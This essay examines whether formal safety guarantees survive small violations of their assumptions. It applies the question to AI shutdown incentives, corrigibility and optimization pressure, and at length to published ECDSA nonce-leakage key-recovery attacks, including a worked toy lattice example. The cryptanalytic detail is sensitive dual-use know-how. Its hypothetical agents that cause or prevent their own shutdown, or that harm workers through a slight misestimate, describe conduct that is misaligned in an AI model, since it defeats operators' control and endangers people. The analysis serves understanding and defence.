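# Safety guarantees whose assumptions hold only approximately

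## What it means for a guarantee to survive small errors

A safety guarantee is a proven statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, this safety property holds". Cryptographers have proved such statements since the 1970s, mostly about encryption and digital signatures, such as "if nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, nobody can read these messages". AI safety researchers have proved statements of the same form about artificial agents, for example that an agent with a certain kind of goal gains nothing by stopping its operators from switching it off. These theorems assume exact conditions, for example that an agent's estimate of a quantity equals the quantity, that a random number comes from a perfectly uniform distribution, or that two payoffs are exactly equal.

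No real system meets the assumptions of a safety theorem exactly. A trained agent's estimates are slightly wrong, and a chip's random numbers are slightly skewed. Because the assumptions are false, the theorem strictly guarantees nothing about the system. Engineers hope for a weaker but more useful result, that a system which nearly meets the assumptions nearly has the property. Mathematicians can prove this for some theorems. For others, an error too small to measure can remove all of the safety, and you can't tell from a theorem's statement alone which kind it is.

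### The worry from cryptography

Cryptography has the longer record here, and parts of it are discouraging. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a retrospective on fifteen years of their own critiques, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) warn that practitioners may not notice the idealized assumptions behind a proof and may expect a protocol to keep its proven security once deployed. One of their examples is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a secret key. Each device sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, with coordinates (x, y). Both then compute a six-digit number from what they exchanged, and the owner checks that the two displays match. In 2009 the cryptographer Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure, but he analyzed a version in which the six digits depend on both coordinates of each point, whereas the real protocol uses only the x-coordinates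 to compute them.

Nine years later Biham and Neumann showed that an interceptor could exploit that difference by changing both y-coordinates to zero in transit. The displays still match because they are calculated without the y-coordinates. Multiplying a point with y = 0 by an even number gives the "point at infinity", which many implementations store as (0, 0), so a device whose secret multiplier is even ends up with the key zero. Each multiplier is even half the time, so in a quarter of attempts both devices end up with a key that the interceptor already knows. The displays would have disagreed with probability 0.999999 under the protocol as Lindell wrote it.

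*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, applies this history to AI. It lists ways in which "provably secure" systems fall short. The formal requirements may omit something an attacker can use, such as a chip's power consumption, or the proof may contain a mistake. The post concludes that a proof of an AI's "friendliness" would have the same weaknesses, and that friendliness is harder to specify than security. MIRI still wants the proofs because it thinks a design has a chance of working only if it is proven.

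MIRI's catalogue mixes different kinds of failure that should be separated. One of its examples, a signature scheme from 2007, was broken because its published proof was wrong, so careful engineering would not have saved it. Bluetooth is the more useful precedent for small errors, because the attack on it works only where the real system differs from the one in the proof.

We can measure an error in an assumption only if the assumption is stated precisely, which can be hard for AI agents. Provable defenses need a precise security assumption, such as the hardness of factoring, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds it unclear what that assumption could be for an AI agent. In a plainer example of the same problem, from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), software can prove that every payment an agent recorded stayed within budget even though the service it paid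 charged an extra fee that nobody recorded. The proof relates the system to a model of it, but somebody still has to provide evidence that the model fits the world.

Small errors may not be dangerous if the agent corrects them itself. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that a sufficiently capable agent that starts close enough to full alignment would work out that it ought to learn human values better, and would then do so, shrinking its remaining error. If that is right, the size of the starting error hardly matters as long as the agent starts inside the basin. But the argument requires an agent that is willing to update its own utility function (the function that scores outcomes for it), and a starting error could damage that willingness. We would therefore still need to know how much error the agent can start with and remain willing to update. *From Barriers to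 Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes the disagreement using the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's names for the two worlds we might live in, "Adversaria" and "Basinland", and takes the view that nobody really knows how hard alignment is.

### Error, tolerance, graceful and knife-edge

Some definitions make the question precise enough to compute with. Take a system S, the set A of all systems that meet a theorem's assumptions exactly, and some measure d of the distance between systems. The *error* of S is its distance from the nearest system that the theorem covers:

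ε(S) = the smallest d(S, a) over all a in A.

Now let L(ε) stand for the largest loss of safety among all systems whose error is at most ε. The loss might be a probability of disaster or an amount of harm, as long as somebody has said which. The original theorem amounts to L(0) = 0. The *tolerance* is the largest error at which the loss stays within some acceptable level λ:

T(λ) = the largest ε for which L(ε) ≤ λ.

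With λ = 0 this is the largest error at which the property still holds outright. A *graceful* guarantee is one whose loss shrinks to zero as the error does:

L(ε) → 0 as ε → 0.

A *knife-edge* guarantee has a fixed, large loss c waiting on the other side of perfection:

L(ε) ≥ c for every ε > 0.

For any acceptable loss below c, the guarantee's tolerance for error is zero, so even making the system a million times more accurate doesn't help if any error remains.

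L never decreases as ε grows, so it approaches a limit as ε shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is graceful if that limit is zero and knife-edge if it is large enough to matter.

A guarantee that degrades gracefully can still be too weak to use. If L(ε) = 1,000,000 × ε, then keeping the loss below 0.01 requires an error below one in a hundred million, which may be out of reach. Cryptographers call a related problem a "tightness gap". Koblitz and Menezes point out that a correct proof with such a gap can give a guarantee that is meaningless at the key sizes people use.

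### What "small" leaves open

Whether an error of 0.001 is small depends on four choices that the number itself doesn't reveal.

Whether a guarantee survives a small error depends partly on how the error is measured. Suppose an agent never sends a forbidden command in the model but sends it one time in a billion in reality. The statistical distance between model and reality, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, is one billionth. Under a measure based on ratios of probabilities, the distance is infinite, because the command has zero probability in the model and a nonzero probability in reality. The appropriate measure depends on how the proof uses the assumption. Reducing the error in one measure can also increase it in another. Koblitz and Menezes describe chip designers who add dummy steps so that an operation takes the same time and power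 whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. This hides the bit from an attacker who measures time or power, but may expose it to one who can make the chip misfire, because a fault changes the output only if it occurs during a real step.

A small average error can coexist with a large worst-case error. An agent's estimates across a million options can be off by 0.01 on average while 999,999 of them are perfect and one is 10,000 too high. Whether that matters depends on how often the agent encounters that option, and an agent that searches for high estimates will find it at once.

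Errors also add up over repeated use. A safeguard with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use has about a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a thousand uses, and a 63% chance in a million. Whether a per-use error is small therefore depends on the number of uses. Leaks of secret information can also accumulate. The signature scheme ECDSA needs a fresh secret random number, called a nonce, for every signature, and the security firm Trail of Bits, in *ECDSA* (2020), points to an attack that recovers the signing key even when less than one bit of a nonce leaks.

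The last choice is whether to assume that errors occur at random or that someone searches for them. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates the difference with a standard normal distribution. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time (the post gives 0.006%, which is the chance of a draw above 4 or below −4). Among a million draws, about 32 exceed 4, so someone who picks the largest is practically certain to get one, even though the probability for each draw is unchanged.

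The cryptographic worry carries over to a well-meant AI agent even when nobody is attacking it. The main reason is that Garrabrant's claim covers any optimization, hostile or not. An agent that compares a million plans and takes the top-scoring one is already searching, and its search includes its own mistakes. The arithmetic of this seems right to me.

### A choice that flips while its value barely moves

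Agents that choose by comparing estimates obey a small piece of mathematics which settles many cases. Let each option i have a true value v(i), and let the agent's estimate u(i) be wrong by at most ε, so that |u(i) − v(i)| ≤ ε for every option. The agent picks the option a with the highest estimate. Call the truly best option b. Then

v(a) ≥ u(a) − ε ≥ u(b) − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the bound on the estimates, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred a. So the option it picks is within 2ε of the best. This bound doesn't depend on the number of options, provided that ε is the worst-case error. If ε is only the average error, the proof fails at its first step, since the agent may have picked a because its estimate was 10,000 too high.

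An arbitrarily small error can change which option an agent picks. For example, a warehouse robot might have two routes, each worth exactly 10 points by its delivery goal. One route is empty. The other runs through an area where people work, and taking it does 50 points of harm on a separate scale that the robot's goal ignores. The designers add a rule that the robot takes the empty route if the two tie, and they prove that a robot with exact estimates never endangers the workers. But if the robot overrates the busy route by 0.001, it compares 10.001 with 10 and takes that route. It loses nothing by its own goal but does 50 points of harm. An error of 0.000000001 has the same result, so L(ε) = 50 for every ε above zero.

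If the empty route were truly worth 10.01, which is 0.01 more than the other route, the robot would choose wrongly only if its errors in estimating the two values favored the other route by more than 0.01 in total. That can't happen if each estimate is within 0.005 of the true value, so the tolerance is 0.005, half the gap. For a gap of g the tolerance is g/2, which may be ample or far too small depending on g.

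A guarantee about the quantity the agent maximizes is therefore graceful, with a loss of at most 2ε. A guarantee about something else that depends on the choice, such as harm, may be knife-edge, because options that are nearly equal in value can be far apart in harm. But if options that differ by g in value never differ by more than K × g in harm, for some fixed K, then the chosen option's harm exceeds the best option's by at most 2Kε, and this guarantee is graceful too.

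Searching harder makes such near-ties matter more. In Garrabrant's second example, someone draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from a target. If the target is 0.499, the highest number is kept unless its distance from 1 exceeds the lowest number's distance from 0 by at least 0.002. With n draws, the probability that the highest number is kept is 1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ. If the target is 0.501, the lowest number is kept with that probability instead.

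| Numbers drawn | Highest number wins, target 0.499 | Highest number wins, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Suppose we want the draw farthest from 0.499 but measure distance from 0.501 by mistake. With ten draws, the mistake has little effect. With a million, it moves the selected draw from one end of the interval to the other, yet loses only about 0.002 of distance, within the 2ε bound of 0.004. The mistake would be harmless if safety depended on distance, but would defeat the guarantee entirely if safety depended on which end the draw came from.

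Designers can also create near-ties deliberately. Utility indifference depends on such a tie: it gives an agent exactly enough utility on shutdown that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the shutdown. The philosopher Thornley cites two theorems according to which, under innocuous-seeming conditions, agents will rarely lack a preference about when they are shut down.

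## How a few leaked nonce bits reveal an ECDSA key

Small errors can do great damage through leaks that accumulate over many uses, as well as through near-ties. Such leaks have exposed many signing keys of ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, which Bitcoin wallets use to sign payments and administrators use to log in to servers. ECDSA's security proofs assume perfectly random nonces, but real signers have often drawn slightly imperfect ones, and researchers have computed their keys from the signatures.

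### The signing equation

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular private key and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps the private key, d, secret and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Only someone who knows d should be able to produce a valid signature.

ECDSA does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get another. Everyone uses the same public point G. Adding k copies of G together gives a point written kG. A computer can calculate kG quickly even when k has 78 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to get from kG back to k. The multiples of G repeat after n additions, where n is a public prime number, so only a multiplier's remainder after division by n (its value "modulo n") matters. On the most common curves, n is close to 2²⁵⁶. The private key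 d is a number between 1 and n − 1, and the public key is the point dG.

To sign a message, the signer first computes its hash h, a fixed-length fingerprint of the message. The signer then draws the nonce k, takes the x-coordinate of kG modulo n as r, and computes

s = (h + r d) / k mod n.

Dividing by k modulo n means multiplying by the number that undoes multiplication by k. The signature is the pair (r, s). To check it, the recipient computes (h/s)G + (r/s)(dG), using only public values. For a genuine signature, (h + r d)/s = k, so this point is kG and its x-coordinate must match r.

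The equation contains two secrets, the key d and the nonce k. Anyone who learns k for one signature can compute the key as d = (s k − h)/r, so a signer must protect the nonce of every signature as carefully as the key itself.

Nobody has proved ECDSA secure by assuming only that k is hard to recover from kG, and the existing proofs also idealize some part of the scheme. The cryptographer Daniel Brown's proof uses the "generic group model", in which an attacker can add points but sees only random labels for them, and so can't exploit anything particular to the curve. Fersch, Kiltz and Poettering later kept the real curve and instead idealized the step that turns the point kG into the number r, treating part of it as a random one-to-one mapping. In both proofs the signer draws each nonce uniformly from 1 to n − 1, independently of the others, and keeps it secret. The proofs hold only if any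 departure from these conditions is tiny, far less than one bit per nonce.

### Repeated and related nonces

The crudest violation is to use a nonce twice. Both signatures then have the same r, so anyone who compares them will notice. Subtracting one signing equation from the other removes d:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n,

and the key follows from k. Sony signed the software for its PlayStation 3 console with one fixed value of k, an incident that Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, in *Minerva*, cite as the standard example. They also mention a security chip in Chromebooks whose nonces an attacker could find by brute force, in which case a single signature is enough.

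Signers still repeat nonces. *Chain Reactions* (2026) concerns nonce collisions on the Polygon blockchain that compromised "MEV searchers", traders who profit from the order in which transactions are processed. A collision can also let the compromise of one key expose another. If two signers happen to use the same k, anyone who knows one signer's key can compute k from that signer's signature, and then use k to compute the other signer's key.

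Two different nonces can also reveal the key if they are related in a known way. Suppose k₂ = αk₁ + β for known constants α and β, as might happen with a simple random number generator that computes each output from the previous one. The two signing equations and this relation give three linear equations in three unknowns, which anyone can solve for the key. *Breaking ECDSA with Two Affinely Related Nonces* (2025) covers this case, which includes plain nonce reuse (α = 1, β = 0). Each nonce might be uniform on its own, so a statistical test of single nonces would not detect the problem.

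### The hidden number problem

Most real failures are milder, and the attacker learns only a few bits of each nonce. Solving the signing equation for k gives

k = t d + a mod n, where t = r/s and a = h/s.

Anyone who has the message and its signature can calculate t and a. If the attacker knows nothing about the nonce k, the equation doesn't rule out any value of d, since every guess at d yields some value of k. But if the attacker knows that k is small, say because its first four bits are zero, only about one guess in 16 yields a permitted nonce.

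Boneh and Venkatesan named the task of finding d from many such equations the "hidden number problem" in 1996. They wanted to support the security of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for two strangers to agree on a key, by proving that the leading bits of a secret in the exchange are as hard to compute as the whole secret. Howgrave-Graham and Smart turned the problem into an attack on signatures, published in 2001. Nguyen and Shparlinski then showed that ECDSA and its predecessor, DSA, are insecure when an attacker can learn the leading bits of the nonces.

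The known bits don't have to be zero. An attacker who knows that a nonce begins 1011 can subtract that part, leaving a small unknown remainder. Knowing the last bits works too. *Improved Attacks on (EC)DSA with Nonce Leakage by Lattice Sieving with Predicate* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) writes the nonce as k = 2ˡk₀ + k₁, where k₁ is the known value of the last l bits. Substituting this into the signature equation and dividing by 2ˡ modulo n gives an equation for k₀, which is smaller than n/2ˡ.

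As a toy example, let n = 101 and suppose that a faulty generator produces only nonces from 1 to 12. An attacker has a signature with (t, a) = (5, 24), so 5d + 24 must leave a remainder between 1 and 12 when divided by 101. Each of the 12 possible nonces corresponds to exactly one key. The attacker can then test each of those keys against a second signature, with (t, a) = (23, 69).

| Nonce assumed for (5, 24) | Key d it implies | Nonce that d implies for (23, 69) |
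|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 44 |
| 2 | 36 | 89 |
| 3 | 16 | 33 |
| 4 | 97 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 22 |
| 6 | 57 | 67 |
| 7 | **37** | **11** |
| 8 | 17 | 56 |
| 9 | 98 | 0 |
| 10 | 78 | 45 |
| 11 | 58 | 90 |
| 12 | 38 | 34 |

Only d = 37 gives a permitted nonce in both columns. The key d = 98 is ruled out only because a nonce cannot be zero. A further signature with (t, a) = (40, 38) confirms the answer, since 40 × 37 + 38 = 1518 = 15 × 101 + 3, so its nonce is 3.

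### How many signatures it takes

A signature with l known nonce bits rules out all but about one in 2ˡ wrong keys. On a 256-bit curve, m such signatures leave about 2^(256 − lm) wrong keys, which is fewer than one once m exceeds 256/l. Identifying the key therefore takes about 64 signatures with four known bits per nonce, or about 256 with one known bit.

The same count works in the toy case. Knowing that a nonce is one of 12 values out of 101 gives log₂(101/12), or about 3.1 bits, and the key has about 6.7 bits, so an attacker should need slightly more than two signatures. On average, 1.2 wrong keys remain after two signatures and 0.13 after three, so the attacker who got down to one key after two was a little lucky.

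How much leakage a 256-bit ECDSA key can tolerate depends on how often it signs. If each signature leaks four bits, ten signatures still leave about 2²¹⁶ possible keys, but about 64 are enough to determine the key. Even a leak of a thousandth of a bit per signature determines the key after about 256,000 signatures. Any fixed leak per signature, however small, therefore breaks ECDSA's guarantee against an attacker with unlimited signatures and computing time. Real attackers have limits on both, and finding the key can be very hard even when the leaked bits leave only one possibility.

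### Finding the key with a lattice

Listing candidate keys works for n = 101 but is infeasible at full size, where a 256-bit signature with four known nonce bits still leaves 2²⁵² candidates. Attackers instead use geometry, which we can follow by hand in the toy case.

The points (5d, 23d) for every whole number d, along with all their shifts by multiples of 101 in either coordinate, form a regular grid called a lattice. Every 101-by-101 square contains 101 of these points, one per key. The true key must have a point near (−24, −69), because adding 24 to its first coordinate and 69 to its second must give the two nonces, which are both between 1 and 12. The middle of that range is 6.5, so the best place to look is around (−17.5, −62.5).

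To find the nearest lattice point, the attacker needs a good basis. A basis is a pair of steps that together reach every point of the lattice, and any lattice has many. With long, slanting steps, a small rounding error moves the answer a long way, so the attacker first runs a reduction algorithm, which replaces them with short, nearly perpendicular ones. Here the new steps are (9, 1), the point for d = 22, and (−2, 11), the point for d = 40. Reaching (−17.5, −62.5) takes −3.14 of the first step and −5.40 of the second. Rounding to −3 and −5 gives the lattice point (−17, −58). Without listing the other eleven candidates, the attacker finds that the key is −3 × 22 − 5 × 40 = −266, which is 37 modulo 101.

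A real attack uses a lattice with roughly one dimension per signature, rather than two in total. Xu and colleagues describe the usual construction, which adds the target as an extra row of the lattice's basis. This turns the nearest-point search into a search for an unusually short vector. That vector contains the unknown parts of all the nonces, and with m signatures its length is at most √(m + 2) × n/2ˡ. More leaked bits make it shorter relative to the lattice's other vectors, so it is easier to find.

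When very little of each nonce leaks, the vector the attacker wants is no longer the shortest one in the lattice. Many cryptographers considered this a "lattice barrier", and an earlier analysis had called a lattice attack on a one-bit leak impossible. In 2021, Albrecht and Heninger got around the barrier with sieving, which builds an enormous collection of lattice vectors and repeatedly subtracts them from each other to make shorter ones. This produces many short vectors, and the attacker can test each against the public key. Xu and colleagues reduced the computation this test takes and recovered a key on a 112-bit curve from one leaked bit per nonce, the first lattice attack of its kind.

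*Attacking ECDSA with Nonce Leakage by Lattice Sieving* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the current lattice records. For a 256-bit curve, the attack needs a lattice of 66 dimensions when four bits of each nonce leak, 87 when three leak, and 129 when two leak. Each figure is close to 256 divided by the number of leaked bits. The four-bit attack takes 7 seconds of processor time, and the three-bit attack takes 634. The two-bit attack took 95 minutes and 219 gibibytes of memory, or 31 minutes and 114 gibibytes with more signatures. The paper also reports breaking a 512-bit curve with a four-bit leak, in 130 dimensions, so doubling the key length doesn't help if twice as many bits leak.

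Sieving in N dimensions takes time roughly proportional to 2^(0.292N), which explains why weak leaks remain hard to use. A one-bit leak on a 256-bit curve would need about 256 dimensions. By this formula, the attack would take about 2³⁷ times as long as the two-bit attack, which took 95 minutes, so it would run for tens of millions of years on the same machine. This is a crude extrapolation, but it matches Gao and colleagues' comparison, which lists no lattice attack for a one-bit leak on a curve of that size.

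An attacker can still reduce the lattice's dimension by collecting many signatures and keeping only those whose t happens to be small. On a 160-bit curve with a one-bit leak, an attack that started from 2²⁵ signatures (about 34 million) used a lattice of 144 dimensions and took 824 minutes and almost two tebibytes of memory. With 2³⁶ signatures, 138 dimensions were enough, and the time fell to 279 minutes.

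Errors in the leaked bits badly weaken a lattice attack. If the attacker misreads a nonce's leading bits, one coordinate of the vector that should be short becomes as large as a random number. Gao and colleagues calculate that an error rate p multiplies the vector's average squared length by 1 + p(2²ˡ − 1), where l is the number of leaked bits. With one reading in ten wrong, the factor is 26.5 for four leaked bits but only 1.3 for one. They recovered a key on a 128-bit curve from a single leaked bit per nonce at that error rate, using 2³¹ signatures.

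### Bleichenbacher's Fourier method

Daniel Bleichenbacher announced a different attack in 2000, which measures the average bias of the nonces instead of fitting all of them at once. Imagine a clock face with n positions and an arrow from the center to the position of each nonce. Uniform nonces point in all directions, so the average of the arrows is close to zero. If every nonce has a leading bit of zero, all the arrows lie in one half of the clock, and their average has length 2/π, or about 0.64. In symbols, the bias of M nonces is

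B = | (1/M) Σ exp(2πi kⱼ/n) |.

The attacker can compute B for any guess at the key by replacing each nonce with t d + a. A wrong guess scatters the arrows and gives a value near 1/√M. The right guess gives 0.64, which stands out after a few hundred signatures, but a 192-bit curve has about 2¹⁹² possible keys, too many to try one by one.

To avoid trying every possible key, the attacker adds and subtracts the equations from different signatures until the combined t is small. The combined equation still contains the same d. With a small t, guesses near the true key also give a large B, so the narrow peak widens and the attacker can test guesses that are far apart. A fast Fourier transform evaluates billions of these guesses at once. This reveals the leading part of the key, and further rounds recover the rest with less computation.

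The method needs many signatures because it combines them. Only a small fraction of combinations have a small enough t, and each combination weakens the signal because the bias of a sum is the product of the separate biases. Four nonces with a bias of 0.64 combine to a bias of about 0.16, and sixteen to less than 0.001. A weaker bias produces a lower peak, so it takes more combinations, and therefore more signatures, to distinguish the peak from noise.

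In exchange, the Fourier attack tolerates errors well. If the attacker reads the leading bit wrongly with probability p, the bias falls from 0.64 to 0.64 × (1 − 2p). An error rate of 1% leaves a bias of 0.62, and 10% leaves 0.51. This is bad for the signer, because noise that ruins a lattice attack may only increase the work a Fourier attack requires.

De Mulder, Hutter and colleagues (2013), in *Using Bleichenbacher's Solution to the Hidden Number Problem to Attack Nonce Leaks*, extracted a 384-bit key from 4,000 signatures that leaked five bits each, although 77 such signatures already leak as many bits as the key contains. Weaker leaks require far more signatures. Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2021), in *LadderLeak*, broke the 192-bit curve P-192 with one leaked bit per nonce, using 2²⁹ signatures (537 million) where the same count gives 192. On the 163-bit curve sect163r1, they used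 2²³ signatures (8.4 million) when every leaked bit was correct and 2²⁴ when 2.7% were wrong. With two leaked bits per nonce, 1,024 signatures were enough.

Aranha and colleagues used 2³⁵ signatures to attack P-192 with 1% errors, 64 times as many as without errors. I don't think the errors account for the whole increase, because the run with errors also took 52 hours instead of 113, and the method lets an attacker use more signatures to shorten the computation.

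### Biased generators in deployed software

Some signers generate biased nonces. Breitner and Heninger (2019), in *Biased Nonce Sense*, searched public blockchains and internet-wide scans for weak signatures and used lattices to compute hundreds of Bitcoin keys, along with dozens of keys for Ethereum, Ripple, web servers and SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. They trace the biased nonces to what look like several implementation mistakes. Such mistakes can leak far more than a few bits. For example, a wallet on Bitcoin's 256-bit curve that fills only half of each nonce with random bits leaks 128 bits per signature, so three signatures are more than the minimum needed to recover the key.

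The usual advice after such cases is to stop relying on a random number generator for nonces. Under the RFC 6979 standard, the signer derives each nonce from the private key and the message with a pseudorandom function, so a new message gets a new nonce and a faulty generator cannot affect it. The SSH program PuTTY had adopted its own similar method by 2001, but for one curve that method made private keys recoverable from signatures.

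As Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, PuTTY generated each nonce by computing a 512-bit hash of the private key and the message and reducing it modulo n. The programmers had designed this method for DSA, where n has 160 bits, and reused the code when they added ECDSA in 2014. On 256-bit and 384-bit curves, the reduction leaves a negligible bias. But on P-521, n has 521 bits, so a 512-bit hash is always smaller than n, the reduction does nothing, and every nonce begins with nine zero bits.

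When each nonce leaks nine bits on this curve, an attacker needs about 521/9, or 58, signatures to have enough information to determine the key. Bäumer and colleagues recovered the key more than half the time from 58 signatures and every time from 60. They ran 1,024 trials for each number of signatures, and no trial took longer than 67 seconds. A lattice attack can therefore succeed with close to the minimum number of signatures when the leak is strong. They tested 24 SSH clients and found biased nonces only in PuTTY.

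A server that a user logs in to can collect the signatures, and so can anyone who reads public code contributions signed with the key. The original disclosure, *CVE-2024-31497* (Bäumer, 2024), lists PuTTY versions 0.68 to 0.80 as affected, together with FileZilla, WinSCP and other programs that bundle PuTTY. Updating the software doesn't protect an old key, because anyone who has about 60 signatures from before the fix can still compute it. Bäumer therefore advised users to revoke every P-521 key they had used with these versions.

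### Nonces that leak while the signer computes

A perfectly random nonce can also leak through the time it takes to compute kG. The computation usually works through the bits of k one at a time, and many programs start at the first bit that isn't zero, so a nonce with a few leading zeros takes slightly less time. Jančár and colleagues found this leak in five cryptographic libraries and a smartcard, although they didn't expect an attack on one of the libraries, wolfSSL, to succeed because it leaked too little.

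On a 256-bit curve, half the nonces have no leading zero, a quarter have exactly one, an eighth have two, and so on. Measuring a nonce's length exactly reveals two bits on average. An attacker can sort signatures by their timing and keep the fastest, which mostly have short nonces. With simulated timings, Jančár and colleagues needed 500 signatures to recover a key. With real measurements, which are noisier, they needed 1,200 for a software library and 2,100 for the smartcard. Their methods also cut the number of signatures needed for TPM-FAIL, an earlier attack on security chips, from about 40,000 to 900.

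The same timing leak is nearly harmless when a program computes dG from the private key, because it reveals only the length of d, however many times the program runs. In signing, the leak reveals the length of a new nonce each time, which gives an attacker more information about d. The programmers of the affected libraries may have judged the leak by its effect in the first case.

The smartcard and its chip were certified under two recognized security standards, but certification didn't catch the problem. The chip's documentation described a fast and a protected version of the curve arithmetic and warned that the fast one had no defense against such measurements. Jančár and colleagues suspect that the card's makers used the fast version by mistake, so the certificate depended on a condition that the finished product didn't meet.

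One repair they recommend is to add n or 2n to each nonce so that all nonces have the same length. This doesn't change kG, since nG adds nothing. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, already did this in the versions that Aranha and colleagues attacked. On curves where n is just below a power of two, the first step of OpenSSL's multiplication then handled the nonce's own leading bit, and a program on the same processor could tell from traces in the memory cache whether that bit was 0 or 1. The program was right more than 99% of the time, and "less than one bit" in the subtitle of *LadderLeak* refers to the small chance of error. The maintainers fixed the flaw in April 2020 by randomizing the calculation's starting coordinates.

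| Attack | Curve size | Leak per signature | Signatures used | Curve size ÷ leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuTTY, Bäumer and colleagues | 521 bits | 9 bits | 58 to 60 | 58 |
| Timing, Jančár and colleagues | 256 bits | about 2 bits, before noise | 500 to 2,100 | 128 |
| Fourier, De Mulder and colleagues | 384 bits | 5 bits | 4,000 | 77 |
| Fourier, Aranha and colleagues | 163 bits | 2 bits | 1,024 | 82 |
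| Fourier, Aranha and colleagues | 192 bits | 1 bit | 537 million | 192 |
| Sieving, Gao and colleagues | 160 bits | 1 bit | 34 million | 160 |

The gap between the last two columns is the protection a signer who leaks nonce bits still gets from attackers' limited computing power. It is almost nothing at nine bits and a factor of millions at one bit. This protection is unproven, and better algorithms have been reducing it. In 2017, lattice specialists considered an attack using a two-bit leak on a 256-bit curve infeasible, but it now takes an afternoon or less.

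Researchers also keep finding new ways to observe nonces. Programmers now write "constant-time" code, which performs the same steps whatever the nonce is. In *Sleep Reveals the Nonce*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) attacked three constant-time libraries by measuring the power supply of small computers. When the operating system puts a program to sleep, power consumption jumps by an amount that depends partly on whether the processor's registers hold zeros. In the library RustCrypto, for instance, the running total in the calculation of kG starts as zeros and stays that way until the first nonzero part of the nonce. They report recovering 20 bits of a nonce with one power reading per run and at most 1,000 runs. By counting bits, 13 nonces that leak 20 bits each are enough to determine a 256-bit key.

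RFC 6979 removes the risk of a bad random number generator, but it doesn't protect the nonce from an attacker who can measure the machine, and it can make the attack easier. The same message always gets the same nonce, so an attacker who can have one message signed repeatedly can average many noisy measurements of that nonce. Sanjaya and Mishra make this point, as do Jančár and colleagues.

Signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers also use secret randomness, and recent attacks exploit leaks of it in a similar way. *Halfspace Learning for Lattice Signature Key Recovery from Signs* (Brinkmann, Kraus and May, 2026) covers HAWK, Falcon and ML-DSA. A single leaked bit of one coordinate of the randomness can reveal that coordinate's sign, and an attacker who collects enough of these signs can recover the key. *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* (Bashiri, Geuenich and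 Mittmann, 2026) analyzes how many signatures an attacker needs when the leaked bit is often wrong.

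## How close to uniform a nonce must be

If an ECDSA key signs q times, imperfect nonces raise a forger's chance of success by at most q times the statistical distance of a single nonce from uniform. For any fixed q, the guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the nonces become less uniform. But if the number of signatures is unlimited, any fixed leak from the nonces, however small, eventually determines the key.

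### Adding up the errors of many nonces

Let δ be the statistical distance between a real nonce and a uniform draw from the numbers 1 to n − 1. *Key Derivation Without Entropy Waste* (Dodis, Pietrzak and Wichs, 2013) relies on the general fact that replacing a uniform secret key with one at distance δ makes any application at most δ less secure. This is because an attack takes the secret as input and either succeeds or fails, so its success is an event, and the replacement can change the probability of any event by at most δ.

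With q nonces the errors add up (own derivation). Imagine a row of q + 1 signers. The first uses only perfect nonces, the second uses one real nonce and then perfect ones, and so on up to the last, who uses only real nonces. Neighbors differ in a single nonce, so the forger's chance of success changes by at most δ from one to the next. The row has q such steps, so

success with real nonces ≤ success with perfect nonces + q δ.

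The argument requires each nonce to be within δ of uniform even given the private key, the earlier nonces and the attacker's measurements. This excludes nonces related by k₂ = αk₁ + β, because k₁ determines k₂, so the distance of k₂ from uniform given k₁ is almost 1.

No better bound holds for every faulty generator (own derivation). Suppose a generator fails with probability δ and outputs 1 when it does. The signature's r is then the x-coordinate of G, so an attacker will notice and can compute the key from that one signature. The chance of at least one failure in q signatures is 1 − (1 − δ)^q, which is close to qδ when qδ is small. If the generator fails one time in a million, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of getting the key from 100,000 signatures.

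For a fixed q, a designer who accepts an extra risk λ can tolerate an error of λ/q per nonce. With no limit on q, the jamming generator eventually reveals the key for every δ above zero, so the guarantee holds only when δ is exactly zero.

### Surplus bits

Even a perfect source of random bits can produce skewed nonces, because n isn't a power of two. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 4 and have three random bits, which give a number from 0 to 7. Taking the remainder after division by 5 makes 0, 1 and 2 twice as likely as 3 and 4, and the distance from uniform is 0.15. With six random bits, the 64 possible strings spread more evenly over the five remainders and the distance falls to 0.0125.

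In general, let N be the number of possible strings and ρ the fractional part of N/(n − 1). Reducing the string modulo n − 1 and adding 1 gives a nonce at distance

δ = ρ(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/N

from uniform (own calculation). Since ρ(1 − ρ) never exceeds a quarter, every surplus bit halves the largest possible error.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out this method in FIPS 186-5, the current edition of its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. The signer draws at least 64 more bits than n has and rejects the conversion if 2ρ(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/N exceeds 2⁻⁶⁴. That quantity is twice the statistical distance, so δ is below 2⁻⁶⁴. The signer could then make 2³² signatures with one key, about 136 a second for a year, and the bias in the nonces would raise a forger's chance of success by at most 2⁻³², about one in four billion.

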